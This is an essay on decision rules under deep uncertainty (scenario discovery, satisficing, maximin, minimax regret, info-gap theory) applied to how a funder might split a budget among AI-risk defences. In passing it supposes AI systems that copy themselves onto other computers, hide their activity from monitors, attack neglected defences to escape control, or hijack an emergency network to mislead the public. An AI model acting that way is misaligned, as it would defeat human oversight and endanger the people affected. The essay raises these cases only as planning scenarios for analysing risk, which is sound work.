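Suppose a plan for cyber hardening fails in 100 of 1,000 simulated futures. The program starts with a box that contains all 1,000, so 10 percent are failures. It then tests cutting a thin slice from either end of each uncertain factor's range. Removing the 100 futures with the fewest attackers might remove no failures, which would leave 900 futures and raise the share of failures to 11.1 percent. If no other slice does better, the program makes that cut and looks for the next one. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2015) describe this as a lenient form of hill climbing, a search that always takes the step that looks best at the time. Because the slices are thin, one bad cut discards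 little data.

The analyst ends up with a rule, which in this case might be that the plan fails if there are more than a certain number of attackers and hospitals take longer than a certain number of weeks to install updates. *REDS* (2019), a paper on extracting such rules from fewer runs, lists three qualities of a good box, drawn from work by Benjamin Bryant and Lempert. The box should contain a large share of all the failures, which is called coverage. It should contain few successes, which gives it high density. It should restrict only a few factors, so that people can understand it.

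These qualities conflict. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the modelling software EMA Workbench, analyses 882 runs, of which 89 are of interest. It follows Bryant and Lempert in removing a tenth of the remaining data with each cut. The first box the program finds holds 45 runs, all of interest, but it misses the other 44 and restricts six factors. A warning with six conditions is hard to act on, so an analyst might well accept some successes in the box in return for a rule with two or three.

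The method also needs many runs. TMIP-EMAT's *PRIM*, the documentation of a similar tool, says that analysts generally use hundreds or thousands, though there is no formal minimum. Running one model more times gives a more accurate description of its failures, but cannot show whether the model is right.

### A water plan for southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies wholesale water to a fast-growing region of southern California. In 2005 it planned to increase groundwater use by 75 percent and recycled water use by 600 percent, without accounting for climate change. Lempert and colleagues describe how, starting in 2007, RAND helped the agency re-examine the plan.

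RAND built a computer model of the region's water and ran the plan in 200 cases, with different assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water and the agency's ability to meet its own targets. The agency defined failure as a total cost, including the cost of any shortages, at least 20 percent above the original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200.

Scenario discovery traced the failures to three conditions occurring together. Precipitation had to fall by at least 10 percent, the share of it that seeps into the region's aquifers had to drop by at least 3 percent, and climate change had to reduce imported water more than expected. If any condition was absent, the plan should do reasonably well. The agency's managers could ask what to do about that combination without first agreeing on how likely it was.

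RAND next tested plans that could change over time. Every five years, the agency would compare projected supply with projected demand and take corrective action if the gap exceeded a preset threshold. Adding these reviews to the 2005 plan, without changing the agency's initial actions, cut failures from 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and the storage of surplus water for dry years, and it failed in 25 cases. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from the reviews and later corrections, and only about five cases from the extra early investment.

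RAND reports that the analysis won support even from people who doubted climate change. They could back the plan because it did not require them to accept a forecast. However, the numbers come from simulated futures, and nobody yet knows how the plan will do over its full term. Failure in 120 of 200 cases also does not mean a 60 percent chance of failure, because the same plan would have failed less often if the sample had included more wet futures. RAND had no good data on what the alternatives would cost, so it ranked them by how hard they would be to carry out. A funder comparing AI defences that compete for the same budget would need more precise cost estimates.

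A second RAND study dealt with a threat closer to the ones in the example. In 2007 the US Congress was considering whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury expected the guarantee to cost taxpayers money, because they assumed Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors over thousands of runs and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. The guarantee saved money over a wide range of values for both. Lempert and colleagues write that the two agencies would have reached a different answer if they had assumed almost any level of compensation other than zero.

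In this study, RAND used a commercial estimate of the chance of a large attack and calculated how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. Many Bayesians would do the same calculation. RAND's approach differs in leaving the final judgement about the probability to Congress.

### Signposts that come too late

The five-yearly reviews in the water plan are an example of adaptive planning. Analysts first identify the assumptions essential to a plan. For each one, they choose a signpost, something observable that would show the assumption failing, and a trigger, the level at which they begin a response agreed in advance. The California agency's signpost was the gap between projected supply and demand, and its trigger was the preset threshold. Agreeing on the trigger beforehand matters because people with money or reputations at stake will later be tempted to explain the evidence away.

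In the investment example, a funder could spend 40 percent of the budget on crisis response now and hold 60 percent in reserve. If a signpost shows in time which threat is coming, the funder spends the reserve on the matching defence. Assuming payoffs are proportional to spending, the crisis response and matching defence together avert 66 points in a biological attack, 48 in a cyberattack and 66 in a loss of control. If the signpost comes too late, only the crisis response is in place, and it averts 12, 12 and 6 points.

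With equal weights on the three scenarios, the adaptive plan averts an average of 60 points when the signpost comes in time and 10 when it comes late. Buying the safeguards at once averts 36.7, so the adaptive plan does better only if the signpost comes in time in more than 53 percent of cases. A funder who adopts the plan to avoid estimating how likely the threats are therefore has to estimate how often the signpost will come in time.

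A warning is useful only if it comes early enough for someone to notice it and respond before the harm occurs. If a vaccine factory takes three years to build and officials review the signposts every two years, a signal may have to appear five years before the attack. Droughts develop over decades, so a water agency can usually wait for its next review, but an AI system that copies itself onto other computers might leave only days to respond. Officials could review the signposts more often, but the factory would still take three years to build.

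A planner can also choose the wrong signpost. A trigger based on the number of people falling ill, for instance, would have responded late to COVID-19, because people without symptoms also spread it. Loss of control raises a similar problem if an AI system can hide what it is doing from the people who monitor it. Some choices also rule out later ones. Analysts sometimes draw adaptive plans like subway maps, marking the stations where a planner can change policies and the points beyond which no change is possible. A funder who lets a team of safety researchers disperse may not be able to reassemble it when the trigger is reached.

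### Where to set the standard

A funder who wants an option that does acceptably in most futures has to define what is acceptable. Simon coined the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that meets a set standard, without holding out for the best. To apply this rule to the example, the funder counts the scenarios in which each investment averts at least the required number of points.

| Standard | Biological defences | Cyber hardening | Loss-of-control safeguards | General crisis response |
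|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 15 points | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 20 points | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 points | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 40 points | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 95 points | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If an option must avert at least 15 points to pass, crisis response passes in all three scenarios and cyber hardening in two. At 20 points, each passes in two, because crisis response averts only 15 points in a loss of control. At 25, crisis response is ahead again. At 40, it passes in none, and the other three options tie. A funder who cares most about loss of control could get the safeguards selected by setting the standard at 95.

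The standard therefore partly determines how much benefits count, as the weights did for the Bayesian. Once an investment meets the standard, further benefits don't count, so at a standard of 15 the 100 points that the safeguards avert in a loss of control are worth no more than the 15 that crisis response averts. This is why the rule can choose an investment that no set of weights would make best.

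Counting passes still gives every future equal weight. Operations researchers noticed in the 1970s that such a count ranks options the same way as expected value does if every future is equally likely and every outcome is worth 1 when it passes and 0 when it fails. At a standard of 20, a planner who splits loss of control into two scenarios with the same payoffs breaks the tie in favour of cyber hardening, by three passes to two.

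Some standards have a justification outside the analysis. The California agency knew roughly how much extra cost it could bear, and a hospital network knows how many days it can run without its computers. "Harm averted from AI" has no obvious threshold of that kind, except perhaps the survival of a society.

### Is robust satisficing a good rule?

Mogensen and Thorstad, two philosophers, ask whether the rule can stand as a principle of rational choice. They point out that the methods are too new, and the policies too long-term, for a track record to show that the rule works in practice as a rule of thumb. Lempert and others at RAND have themselves said that their claim to improve decisions needs testing. For now, Mogensen and Thorstad argue, the case for the rule has to rest on its theoretical appeal.

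They find that its advocates have not stated it precisely. A policy might have to do acceptably in many possible futures, as in the table above, or have an acceptable average payoff under many of the probability assignments that the evidence allows. "Acceptable" could mean a fixed level of payoff or a small regret, measured against the best available option. In their 2003 book, Lempert, Popper and Bankes define a robust strategy by small regret, but they do not say how small.

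The main argument for robustness is an objection to relying on a best guess about the probabilities. The philosopher John Broome advises governments facing climate change to estimate the probabilities as well as they can and then maximise expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the policy with the highest expected value on the best guess may be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence does not rule out. They think it unwise to ignore those alternatives, and that a policy should be favoured by a large share of the probability assignments the evidence allows, not just one.

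Saying that a policy does acceptably across a large part of the set of candidate probabilities requires a way to measure parts of that set. If the measure is itself a probability, the candidates reduce to a single probability. For example, a funder who gives even odds to 10 percent and 40 percent as the probability of a loss of control should act as if it were 25 percent. Savage made this objection long ago. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest denying that any member of the set is the correct one, so that the measure describes how much support a policy has rather than how likely anything is. They are not sure that this will persuade people, partly because RAND researchers often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. The reply also fails when a policy is judged by the number of futures in which it does acceptably, because exactly one future will happen.

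One can seek a robust option without settling for a satisfactory one. In 1966 the management scientist Martin Starr proposed choosing the option that is best under the largest share of probability assignments. RAND's researchers cite this rule, the domain criterion, as an inspiration. The example shows how it differs from accepting a satisfactory option. If every point in the triangle of possible assignments counts equally, the shares are as follows.

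| Investment | Highest average payoff | Average of at least 15 | Average of at least 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological defences | 36% | 78% | 50% |
| Cyber hardening | 23% | 95% | 45% |
| Loss-of-control safeguards | 40% | 80% | 54% |
| General crisis response | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Starr's rule ranks the safeguards first and crisis response last. Satisficing with a standard of 15 points ranks crisis response first, but with a standard of 30 points it gives the same order as Starr's rule. In this comparison, how much satisficing differs from optimising depends on the standard.

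Simon's own reason for satisficing does not help much here, because it applies to someone who meets options one at a time, such as a person looking for a flat, and saves effort by taking the first that is good enough. A funder with four investments side by side has already done the search. If the only standard is a pass mark, the funder may choose a policy even when another does better in every future, as long as both pass. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating the standard as a minimum requirement, so that the funder can reject such dominated options on other grounds.

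A better reason, in their view, comes from the theory of voting, if each probability assignment is treated as a voter. Under Starr's rule, each one votes for its favourite option, as in an ordinary election. Under satisficing, it votes for every option it finds acceptable, as in approval voting. In ordinary elections, similar options can split the vote. If 60 percent of voters prefer a carbon tax with a subsidy to a tax alone, the combined policy wins. But if the ballot lists two versions of the combined policy, each may get 30 percent, and the tax alone wins with 40.

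The same can happen to a funder. Suppose the list includes two versions of the loss-of-control safeguards, each slightly better than the other under half of the assignments that favour them. Each version is then best under about 20 percent of assignments, and biological defences rank first with 36 percent. If options were ranked by how often they meet a fixed standard of 30 points, each version would do roughly as well as the single version did, and either would still rank above biological defences. A ranking should not depend on how many versions of a policy someone lists, because a policy can always be divided into more.

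Approval voting has this advantage only if the standard is fixed. Suppose instead that an investment is satisfactory when its regret is at most 15 points. Without the safeguards on the list, cyber hardening is satisfactory in two scenarios, and biological defences and crisis response in one each. Adding the safeguards raises the best payoff in a loss of control from 20 to 100 points. Cyber hardening is then no longer satisfactory in that scenario, and biological defences tie with it for first place, although neither investment has changed. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore advise against the regret measure that RAND usually prefers. They add that a catastrophe would still be a catastrophe if no available action could have prevented it, so a standard for avoiding one should not depend on the options.

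Lempert, Popper and Bankes used regret because decision makers want choices that will not look foolish in hindsight. That may describe officials accurately, but it is weak support for a rule meant to prevent disasters. Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge that the voting argument has a gap too. It shows that approval voting improves on ordinary elections, but other voting methods use no standard at all, and one of those might be better still. Mogensen and Thorstad reach no firm verdict on the rule.

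RAND's researchers have answered some of this criticism. They say that robust decision making is meant to reduce a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for decision makers to weigh, not to determine the best strategy. On this view, the method does not claim to provide the exact rule that a philosopher might ask for. The reply is fair but incomplete, because analysts still choose which failures to count and which trade-offs to display, and they need some idea of what a good decision is to make those choices.

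Other defenders concede that the method uses probabilities implicitly, and say its purpose is to stop people from changing plans drastically because of a speculative estimate. They compare it to building a lift several times stronger than the calculated load requires, in case the calculation has missed something. A statistical version of this defence is that the option with the highest estimated payoff is often one whose payoff the model overestimates, so a cautious rule applied to a crude model may do better than choosing the highest estimate. That is plausible, but a Bayesian can correct for the same error by discounting extreme estimates, and nobody has shown which correction works better for AI policy.

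### Using these methods on AI governance

Advocates of these methods have proposed applying them to AI governance and give four reasons. Technology and society affect each other in ways that simple models leave out. Companies, governments and citizens want different things. Nobody can put well-founded probabilities on the main uncertainties. And AI changes quickly, so policies have to keep working as conditions change.

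Their proposal starts with an agent-based model, a simulation in which many actors follow their own rules and respond to one another. The actors would include AI developers, regulators, members of the public and perhaps AI systems. Analysts would vary the uncertain factors, along with policies such as transparency rules or funding for safety research. Standard economic models tend to assume that markets are in balance and that people foresee the future correctly. Neither assumption suits a sudden advance in AI, so the proponents prefer an agent-based model.

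A search algorithm would first look for futures in which things go badly, and then for packages of policies that do well in them. It would keep every package that can't be improved on one goal without doing worse on another, rather than combining the goals into one score. Analysts would then retest those packages across tens of thousands of futures and discard the ones that do well only in the futures they were designed for. They would then present the remaining packages and their trade-offs to decision-makers.

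Keeping the goals separate avoids deciding too early how much innovation is worth how much safety. Critics reply that some people's values have to lose in the end, so funders might as well combine the goals openly from the start. The critics have a point when the budget is fixed, since the funder must eventually pick one package. Still, seeing the trade-offs first may change which package the funder picks.

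The proposal's greater weakness is the model. RAND's water model rested on reasonably well-understood facts about rain, aquifers and demand. A model of AI governance would need rules for how developers respond to regulation and whether a highly capable system would resist control, and experts disagree about both. Bankes (2002), in *Tools and techniques for developing policies for complex and uncertain systems*, treats this as normal for complex systems. He wants many models instead of one because no model simpler than the system itself can predict it in detail. But if every model leaves out the same mechanism, thousands of runs will give consistent but wrong results.

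The advocates concede that such models oversimplify, that the computing can take weeks or longer, and that officials may struggle with results full of scenarios and caveats. They have published an outline that sketches two applications, to fairness and to existential risk, but no results. Mengesha and colleagues have piloted a different method, capability-based planning, for AI emergencies.

Language models could now play the actors in a simulation, so analysts would not have to write rules for each one. Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, warns that this may defeat the purpose of exploring. She argues that when a simulation produces fluent prose, policymakers tend to ask one question and judge one answer instead of varying the assumptions and comparing many runs, so they could come away with a single forecast. Language models also tend to produce likely outputs, while a stress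 test needs unusual futures. Chen draws on design theory and related research, but did not test her argument on policymakers.

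## The case for guarding against the worst case

A water agency whose plan fails in 25 of 200 simulated futures can reasonably call that a good result, because if one of those 25 happens, the agency pays more than it hoped and then changes the plan. After human extinction, or under permanent rule by an AI system, nobody could change the plan. Counting successes across futures, or averaging payoffs over them, allows good results in some futures to offset bad ones in others. But only one future will happen, and if it is an irreversible catastrophe, the harm averted in the other futures won't make up for it.

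A Bayesian can reply that the payoffs should account for irreversibility, by giving an outcome with no recovery a very large negative value. This works if people know the probability at least roughly. When the loss is enormous, though, the whole budget can depend on the difference between two tiny probabilities that nobody can tell apart. Experience eventually corrects most bad estimates, but here only the catastrophe itself would do so. Some decision theorists therefore ignore the probabilities and choose by the payoffs alone.

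### Maximin

The statistician Abraham Wald took his rule from the theory of games. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player can expect the opponent to look for the most damaging reply, so it makes sense to judge each move by the worst that could follow. Wald applied the same reasoning to choices with no opponent. The rule, maximin, is to find the lowest payoff of each investment c and buy the one whose lowest payoff is highest:

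choose c to maximise min_s w(c, s)

The worst payoffs in the example are 0 for biological defences, 10 for cyber hardening, 0 for the loss-of-control safeguards and 15 for general crisis response. A funder who follows Wald therefore funds crisis response. If the budget can be split and payoffs are proportional to money, the funder instead chooses something like the earlier three-way split, which averts at least 30 points in every scenario.

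Some AI threats could come from opponents who, like players in a game, adapt to a government's defences, and this is a reason to plan for the worst case. A terrorist group may notice which defences a government has neglected and attack there, and an AI system trying to escape human control might do the same. Critics of maximin often say that nature is not an opponent, and this objection holds for accidents. Accidents are not aimed at neglected defences, so the analogy with a game gives no reason to expect the worst from them.

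Crisis response is also an odd choice for somebody worried about an irreversible loss of control, because it averts only 15 points of harm in that case, while the safeguards avert 100. The table shows harm averted, but the worst case ordinarily means the one with the most harm remaining. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without any defences a biological attack would do 100 points of harm, a cyberattack 80 and a loss of control 1,000. The most harm that could remain is then 1,000 points with biological defences, 980 with cyber hardening, 900 with the safeguards and 985 with crisis response, so maximin favours the safeguards. Before using the rule, a funder therefore has to decide whether to apply it to the harm averted or the harm remaining, and the argument from irreversibility supports the second.

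### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage, whose axioms support the Bayesian view, also proposed a rule without probabilities, in 1951. He replaced each payoff with its regret, the measure that RAND's analysts later adopted:

r(c, s) = max_c′ w(c′, s) − w(c, s)

Here c′ ranges over all the investments on the list. The funder finds each investment's largest regret and buys the investment whose largest regret is smallest. The best payoffs in the three scenarios are 90, 60 and 100.

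| Investment | Regret in B | Regret in C | Regret in L | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological defences | 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Cyber hardening | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Loss-of-control safeguards | 90 | 50 | 0 | 90 |
| General crisis response | 60 | 30 | 85 | 85 |

Minimax regret ranks cyber hardening first. The harm that each scenario would do without defences cancels out when an investment's result is subtracted from the best available result in that scenario, so the rule avoids the ambiguity in maximin. It is also less pessimistic than maximin, because a scenario in which every investment does badly produces little regret and hardly affects the choice.

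As with the regret version of satisficing, though, adding an option can change the ranking. Suppose somebody proposes a second safeguards programme that averts 115 points in a loss of control but has drawbacks that bring its payoff to −10 in each of the other two scenarios. The best payoff in a loss of control then rises from 100 to 115.

| Investment | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
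|---|---|---|
| Biological defences | 100 | 115 |
| Cyber hardening | 80 | 95 |
| First safeguards programme | 90 | 90 |
| General crisis response | 85 | 100 |
| Second safeguards programme | – | 100 |

The first safeguards programme now wins, although nothing about it has changed and the funder doesn't buy the new option. The original list had the same problem. If the funder were choosing only between cyber hardening and the first safeguards programme, the largest regret would be 80 for cyber hardening and 50 for the safeguards, so the safeguards would win. Adding biological defences raises the safeguards' largest regret to 90, so cyber hardening wins instead.

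A new option can be a good reason to reconsider the old ones. If several respected laboratories offer safeguards programmes, the funder may infer that the problem is more urgent, or more tractable, than it seemed. The payoffs or the list of scenarios should then change too. In the example neither changes, so the reversal comes from the arithmetic alone. This is a serious defect for a public budget, because an advocate could win money for one programme by proposing another that nobody intends to fund. Comparing the options in pairs removes the influence of the others, but it can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

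The statistician Herman Chernoff also questioned whether differences between payoffs measure regret at all. A drop from 100 points to 20 and a drop from 80 to 0 both count as a regret of 80, although the second leaves people with no protection. Someone who guards against the worst case because some outcomes are unbearable has a reason to treat the two drops differently.

### Hurwicz's mixture of best and worst

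The economist Leonid Hurwicz, who later shared a Nobel prize for other work, suggested looking at the best payoff as well as the worst. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he set out his approach in short notes for the Cowles Commission, an economic research body, in 1951. With α as a number between 0 and 1 that expresses pessimism, each investment gets the score

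H(c) = α × min_s w(c, s) + (1 − α) × max_s w(c, s)

At α = 1 this is maximin, and at α = 0 the funder considers only the best case. In the example, the safeguards score highest for any α below 0.8, cyber hardening scores highest from 0.8 to about 0.86, and crisis response scores highest above that.

A funder can find a value for α by considering an investment that averts 100 points in one scenario and nothing in the other, with no information about which will occur. If averting 20 points for certain would be just as good, α is 0.8. α is still a weight, but it applies to the best and worst payoffs rather than to named threats. In the example, small differences in α change which investment the funder buys.

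The score also ignores everything between the extremes. An investment that averts 1 point in 99 scenarios and 0 in the last ties with one that averts 0 in the 99 and 1 in the last. This tie seems reasonable only if one takes ignorance as seriously as Hurwicz did. A funder who knows nothing about the scenarios has no reason to consider the 99 together more likely than the last one, since somebody could have listed the 99 as a single scenario.

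### Milnor's conditions

In *Games Against Nature*, Milnor (1951) examined which reasonable conditions each of these rules satisfies. The results became widely known when he published them as a book chapter in 1954. Under all the rules here, one option beats another if it does better in every scenario, and the names of the scenarios don't matter. The rules differ on four further conditions.

| Condition | Rules that break it |
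|---|---|
| Adding an option does not change how the others rank | Minimax regret |
| Adding the same amount to every payoff in one scenario does not change the ranking | Maximin, Hurwicz |
| Splitting a scenario into identical copies does not change the ranking | Equal weights |
| A coin toss between two equally good options is at least as good as either | Hurwicz, unless α = 1 |

Switching from harm averted to harm remaining is an example of the second condition, since it subtracts a fixed amount from each column. Cyber hardening and the safeguards provide an example for the last condition. Both score 20 when α is 0.8, but tossing a coin between them gives average payoffs of 5, 35 and 60, which score only 16 under Hurwicz's formula, even though either result of the toss leads to an option that scores 20.

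No rule meets all the conditions, so a funder who picks a rule is also choosing which condition to give up. The second seems the easiest to give up when a catastrophe is possible. Someone who thinks help matters more where the remaining harm is greatest will not accept that a fixed amount of harm in one column is irrelevant. Giving up the first is harder to defend, at least where interested parties can add to the list.

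Like Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret, maximin can also fail to favour an option that is never worse than another and sometimes better. Suppose an improved version of biological defences averts 20 points in a cyberattack instead of 10 and is otherwise the same. Its worst payoff is still 0, its best still 90 and its largest regret still 100, so all three rules rank the two versions equally. A funder can avoid this by discarding dominated options first, or by comparing the next-worst payoffs to break the tie.

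*Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson 2022) shows that repairs of this kind cannot preserve every condition. In a simple example, one option pays 2 in the first scenario and 1 in the second, and another pays 1 and 2. If nothing is known about the scenarios, the two options should rank equally. When the second scenario is split into two identical copies, the payoffs become (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2). If splitting makes no difference, the options still rank equally. A third option that pays (2, 2, 1) has the same payoffs as the second in a different order, so it should rank equally with the second, and therefore with the first. But it should also rank above the first, because it pays more in one scenario and the same in the other two.

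The conditions can't all be met, and Gustafsson thinks the one to drop is the condition about splitting scenarios. The usual complaint against equal weights, that they change when a planner divides a threat in two, then applies to every plausible rule for choosing under ignorance. Maximin avoids it, but only by giving no value to improvements outside the worst case. This weakens one of the main reasons for preferring maximin to a simple average.

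### The precautionary argument

The most practical defence of maximin is the precautionary principle, the idea that society should act against a grave threat before anyone has proved how likely it is. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, traces a careful version of this idea to the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls thought maximin sensible when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little for anything above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options.

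The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions. In his example, one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Few people who had no idea of the odds would risk being shot for an extra $50. Gardiner thought climate change and genetically modified crops met the conditions, and the theorist Jon Elster made a similar argument about nuclear power. Sunstein remarks that the examples of modified crops and nuclear power now look badly out of date. People evidently assume too easily that the gains they would give up are small.

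A common objection is that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite aversion to risk, who would give up near-certain prosperity to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. Sunstein answers that this objection relies on probabilities the chooser doesn't have. He also rejects the Bayesian argument that every choice reveals probabilities anyway. An observer could infer probabilities from his two Labradors' decisions about strangers and passing cars, he argues, but that doesn't make the numbers a sound basis for action. Similarly, a funder who buys the safeguards may act as if loss of control were likely without having grounds to think so.

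Sunstein takes more seriously the objection that complete ignorance is rare. Regulators can often say that a risk lies between 1 and 5 percent, even if they know nothing about where in that range it falls. A funder in that position can compare each investment's lowest average payoff across that range of probabilities, which is less drastic than comparing worst scenarios.

Rawls's second condition causes more difficulty in practice. People hardly need a theory to recommend precaution when little is lost by it, but in real disputes it usually requires giving up a good deal. Sunstein therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people lose by avoiding it. People can answer both questions roughly without probabilities. Sunstein would use maximin when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different,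 and the precaution does not cause very large losses.

In the investment table, crisis response does poorly on this test. Compared with cyber hardening, it raises the worst payoff from 10 to 15 but lowers the best from 60 to 30. That trade is attractive only if the 5 points matter enormously, for example because a society that loses them cannot recover. The case for guarding against the worst case is stronger when we use the numbers for harm remaining. The safeguards lower the worst result by at least 80 points compared with any other investment, and give up at most 90 points of protection in a biological attack.

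A funder with a fixed budget faces a problem that a regulator deciding on a single technology may not. Sunstein imagines a society facing many potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability and as many lesser ones of known probability, some of them 90 percent likely. It can remove any hazard, but at a high price. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on the first catastrophic hazard or two and have nothing left for very bad events that will almost certainly happen. He mentions experiments in which people choosing how to distribute goods preferred the highest average, provided nobody fell below a set minimum. A funder who applied that rule with a floor of 10 points and equal weights would buy cyber hardening, which averages 30 points against 25 for crisis response.

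Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being. He allows an exception when the worst case is very bad and not improbable, but ordinary cost-benefit analysis may then recommend the same precautions. In a later essay he is somewhat more favourable, concluding that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more is imprudent. He lists AI as a possible case.

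### When precaution has a worst case too

Strict limits on AI could prevent a loss of control. They could also delay a vaccine that AI would have helped to discover, and in the worst case, a pandemic that the vaccine would have stopped arrives during the delay. If only one country adopts the limits, a less careful one might build the dangerous system first. As Sunstein argued in *The Paralyzing Principle*, every option in such choices carries risks, so someone who tries to guard against all of them must reject every option, including doing nothing.

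Maximin compares the worst outcome of each policy and selects the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst result of restricting AI is slower medical progress and the worst result of allowing it is extinction, someone following maximin would restrict it. But people can usually imagine a path from either policy to extinction. Then the worst cases are equal, and the rule provides no basis for choosing between the policies, even if one path is far more believable than the other.

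Sunstein also wants regulators to consider best cases, since a new technology may bring what he calls miracles. If two policies have similar worst cases and one has a much better best case, he would choose that one. This counts against a general ban on AI, which could give up large improvements in health and safety. It counts less against vaccine capacity or better computer security, which reduce harm without giving up much of what AI could offer. The precautionary argument is therefore stronger for the defences in the table than for limits on the technology, although it does not determine which defence to buy first.

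### Far-fetched cases

A single scenario can decide a maximin choice, however improbable it is. Suppose someone describes a fourth scenario, in which an AI system takes over the emergency communications network that crisis response funds and uses it to mislead the public. Crisis response now does harm, with a payoff of −20, and cyber hardening becomes the maximin choice if it averts at least 10 points in this scenario. The funder would then switch the whole purchase because someone described a new scenario, and another scenario may switch it back.

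Gardiner replies that only realistic threats should count. Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has made at least a rough judgement of its probability. That judgement matters a great deal, because a scenario that is ignored when it falls just below the threshold of plausibility can settle the choice alone once it crosses that threshold. If the choice rested on a probability-weighted average instead, a small change in a scenario's probability would usually have a small effect.

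Disagreements about AI are often about this threshold. Suppose two funders use minimax regret to choose among the original four investments. The one who thinks loss of control is credible buys cyber hardening. The other dismisses it as science fiction, removes it from the table, and buys biological defences, whose largest regret then falls from 100 to 50. Neither has written down a probability, but they disagree, as two Bayesians would, about how likely loss of control is.

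Milnor's conditions do not settle the matter either. Puppe and Schlag (2006) let the range of possible payoffs differ between scenarios. If the ranges overlap, Milnor's original conditions still single out maximin. If every outcome in some scenarios is worse than any outcome in the others, a rule that ignores those bad scenarios can also satisfy the conditions. The figures for harm remaining fit this second case, because a loss of control leaves at least 900 points of harm and the other scenarios leave at most 100. So the formal case for maximin is weakest when one threat is much worse than all the others, which is the situation that the argument from irreversibility started from.

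### Info-gap theory

Info-gap theory, which Yakov Ben-Haim developed, is a way to measure how wrong a best estimate could be before a plan fails. The analyst sets a minimum standard, then gradually increases the possible error around the estimate. The most robust plan is the one that still meets the standard with the largest error. Engineers have used the theory for buildings under uncertain loads, and conservation biologists have used it to manage endangered species.

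Suppose a funder's best guess is that the threat will be a loss of control, where the safeguards avert an estimated 100 points and cyber hardening 20. The safeguards are untested, so each unit of error could lower their payoff by 50 points. Cyber hardening has a longer record, and a unit of error costs it only 5. The robustness of an investment is the largest error h that satisfies

estimated payoff − (loss per unit of error × h) ≥ standard

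With a standard of 15 points, the safeguards tolerate an error of 1.7 units and cyber hardening tolerates 1. With a standard of 10, the safeguards tolerate 1.8 and cyber hardening 2, so the order reverses. The theory is useful for showing such reversals, because a funder can see how much less error each investment tolerates when the target is more ambitious.

Moshe Sniedovich, a fierce critic of info-gap decision theory, objects that it is maximin under another name. For every size of error, the analyst assumes the worst value within that distance of the estimate, then picks the option that can tolerate the largest error and still perform acceptably. Ben-Haim replies that he does not look for the worst outcome over all possibilities, which might have no limit, and that he wants a plan to be good enough rather than to have the best possible worst case. Sniedovich seems right about the mathematics,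 since he has shown that the calculation can be written as a maximin problem. But the method still has a different purpose, because a funder can use it to learn how much error a plan can tolerate without having to decide how much error is possible.

Sniedovich's other, more damaging charge is that under severe uncertainty the first estimate is probably far from the truth, and a search that spreads outwards from it covers mainly the possibilities close to it. At an error of 2 units, the safeguards avert nothing and cyber hardening still averts 10 points, although the safeguards looked more robust at the standard of 15. The analysis also doesn't show the funder that the safeguards avert nothing in a biological attack, because it began with the guess that the threat would be a loss of control. Defenders reply that people have to start from the best estimate they have. That is reasonable for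 ordinary cyberattacks, where past losses give the estimate some support. But for a loss of control, two funders who start from different guesses can each find that their own plan is the robust one.

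## The case for using a range of probabilities or several models

Sunstein describes a regulator who knows only that a risk lies between 1 and 5 percent. The regulator cannot justify any single probability, but can still reject 50 percent. Planning only for the worst case would ignore that knowledge. Some economists, philosophers and statisticians therefore recommend keeping every probability that the evidence does not rule out and using the whole set to make the decision.

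In the example, suppose the evidence rules out any assignment that gives one of the three scenarios a probability below some floor, f. The remaining assignments form a smaller triangle in the middle of the triangle of all possible assignments. A funder who lowers f admits more ignorance about the probabilities, and the smaller triangle grows, from a single point with equal probabilities when f is one third to the full triangle when f is zero.

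### The highest lower value

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed judging each option by its lowest average payoff across the set, and choosing the option whose lowest average is highest. This lowest average, or lower value, is easy to find here. Each scenario must get at least f, and the remaining 1 − 3f goes to the scenario in which the investment does worst:

lower value(c) = f × [w(c, B) + w(c, C) + w(c, L)] + (1 − 3f) × min_s w(c, s)

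Cyber hardening's payoffs add up to 90 and its worst payoff is 10, so its lower value is 90f + 10(1 − 3f), which simplifies to 10 + 60f. The same calculation gives 100f for biological defences, 110f for the safeguards and 15 + 30f for crisis response.

| Floor f | Biological defences | Cyber hardening | Loss-of-control safeguards | General crisis response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 33.3 | 30 | 36.7 | 25 |
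| 0.25 | 25 | 25 | 27.5 | 22.5 |
| 0.18 | 18 | 20.8 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 16 | 11 | 18 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 15 |

The safeguards win if f is above 0.2, cyber hardening wins if it is between one sixth and 0.2, and crisis response wins if it is below one sixth. The payoffs stay the same, so the winner changes only because the funder admits more ignorance. The rule is the same as equal weighting at one end of the table and Wald's maximin at the other.

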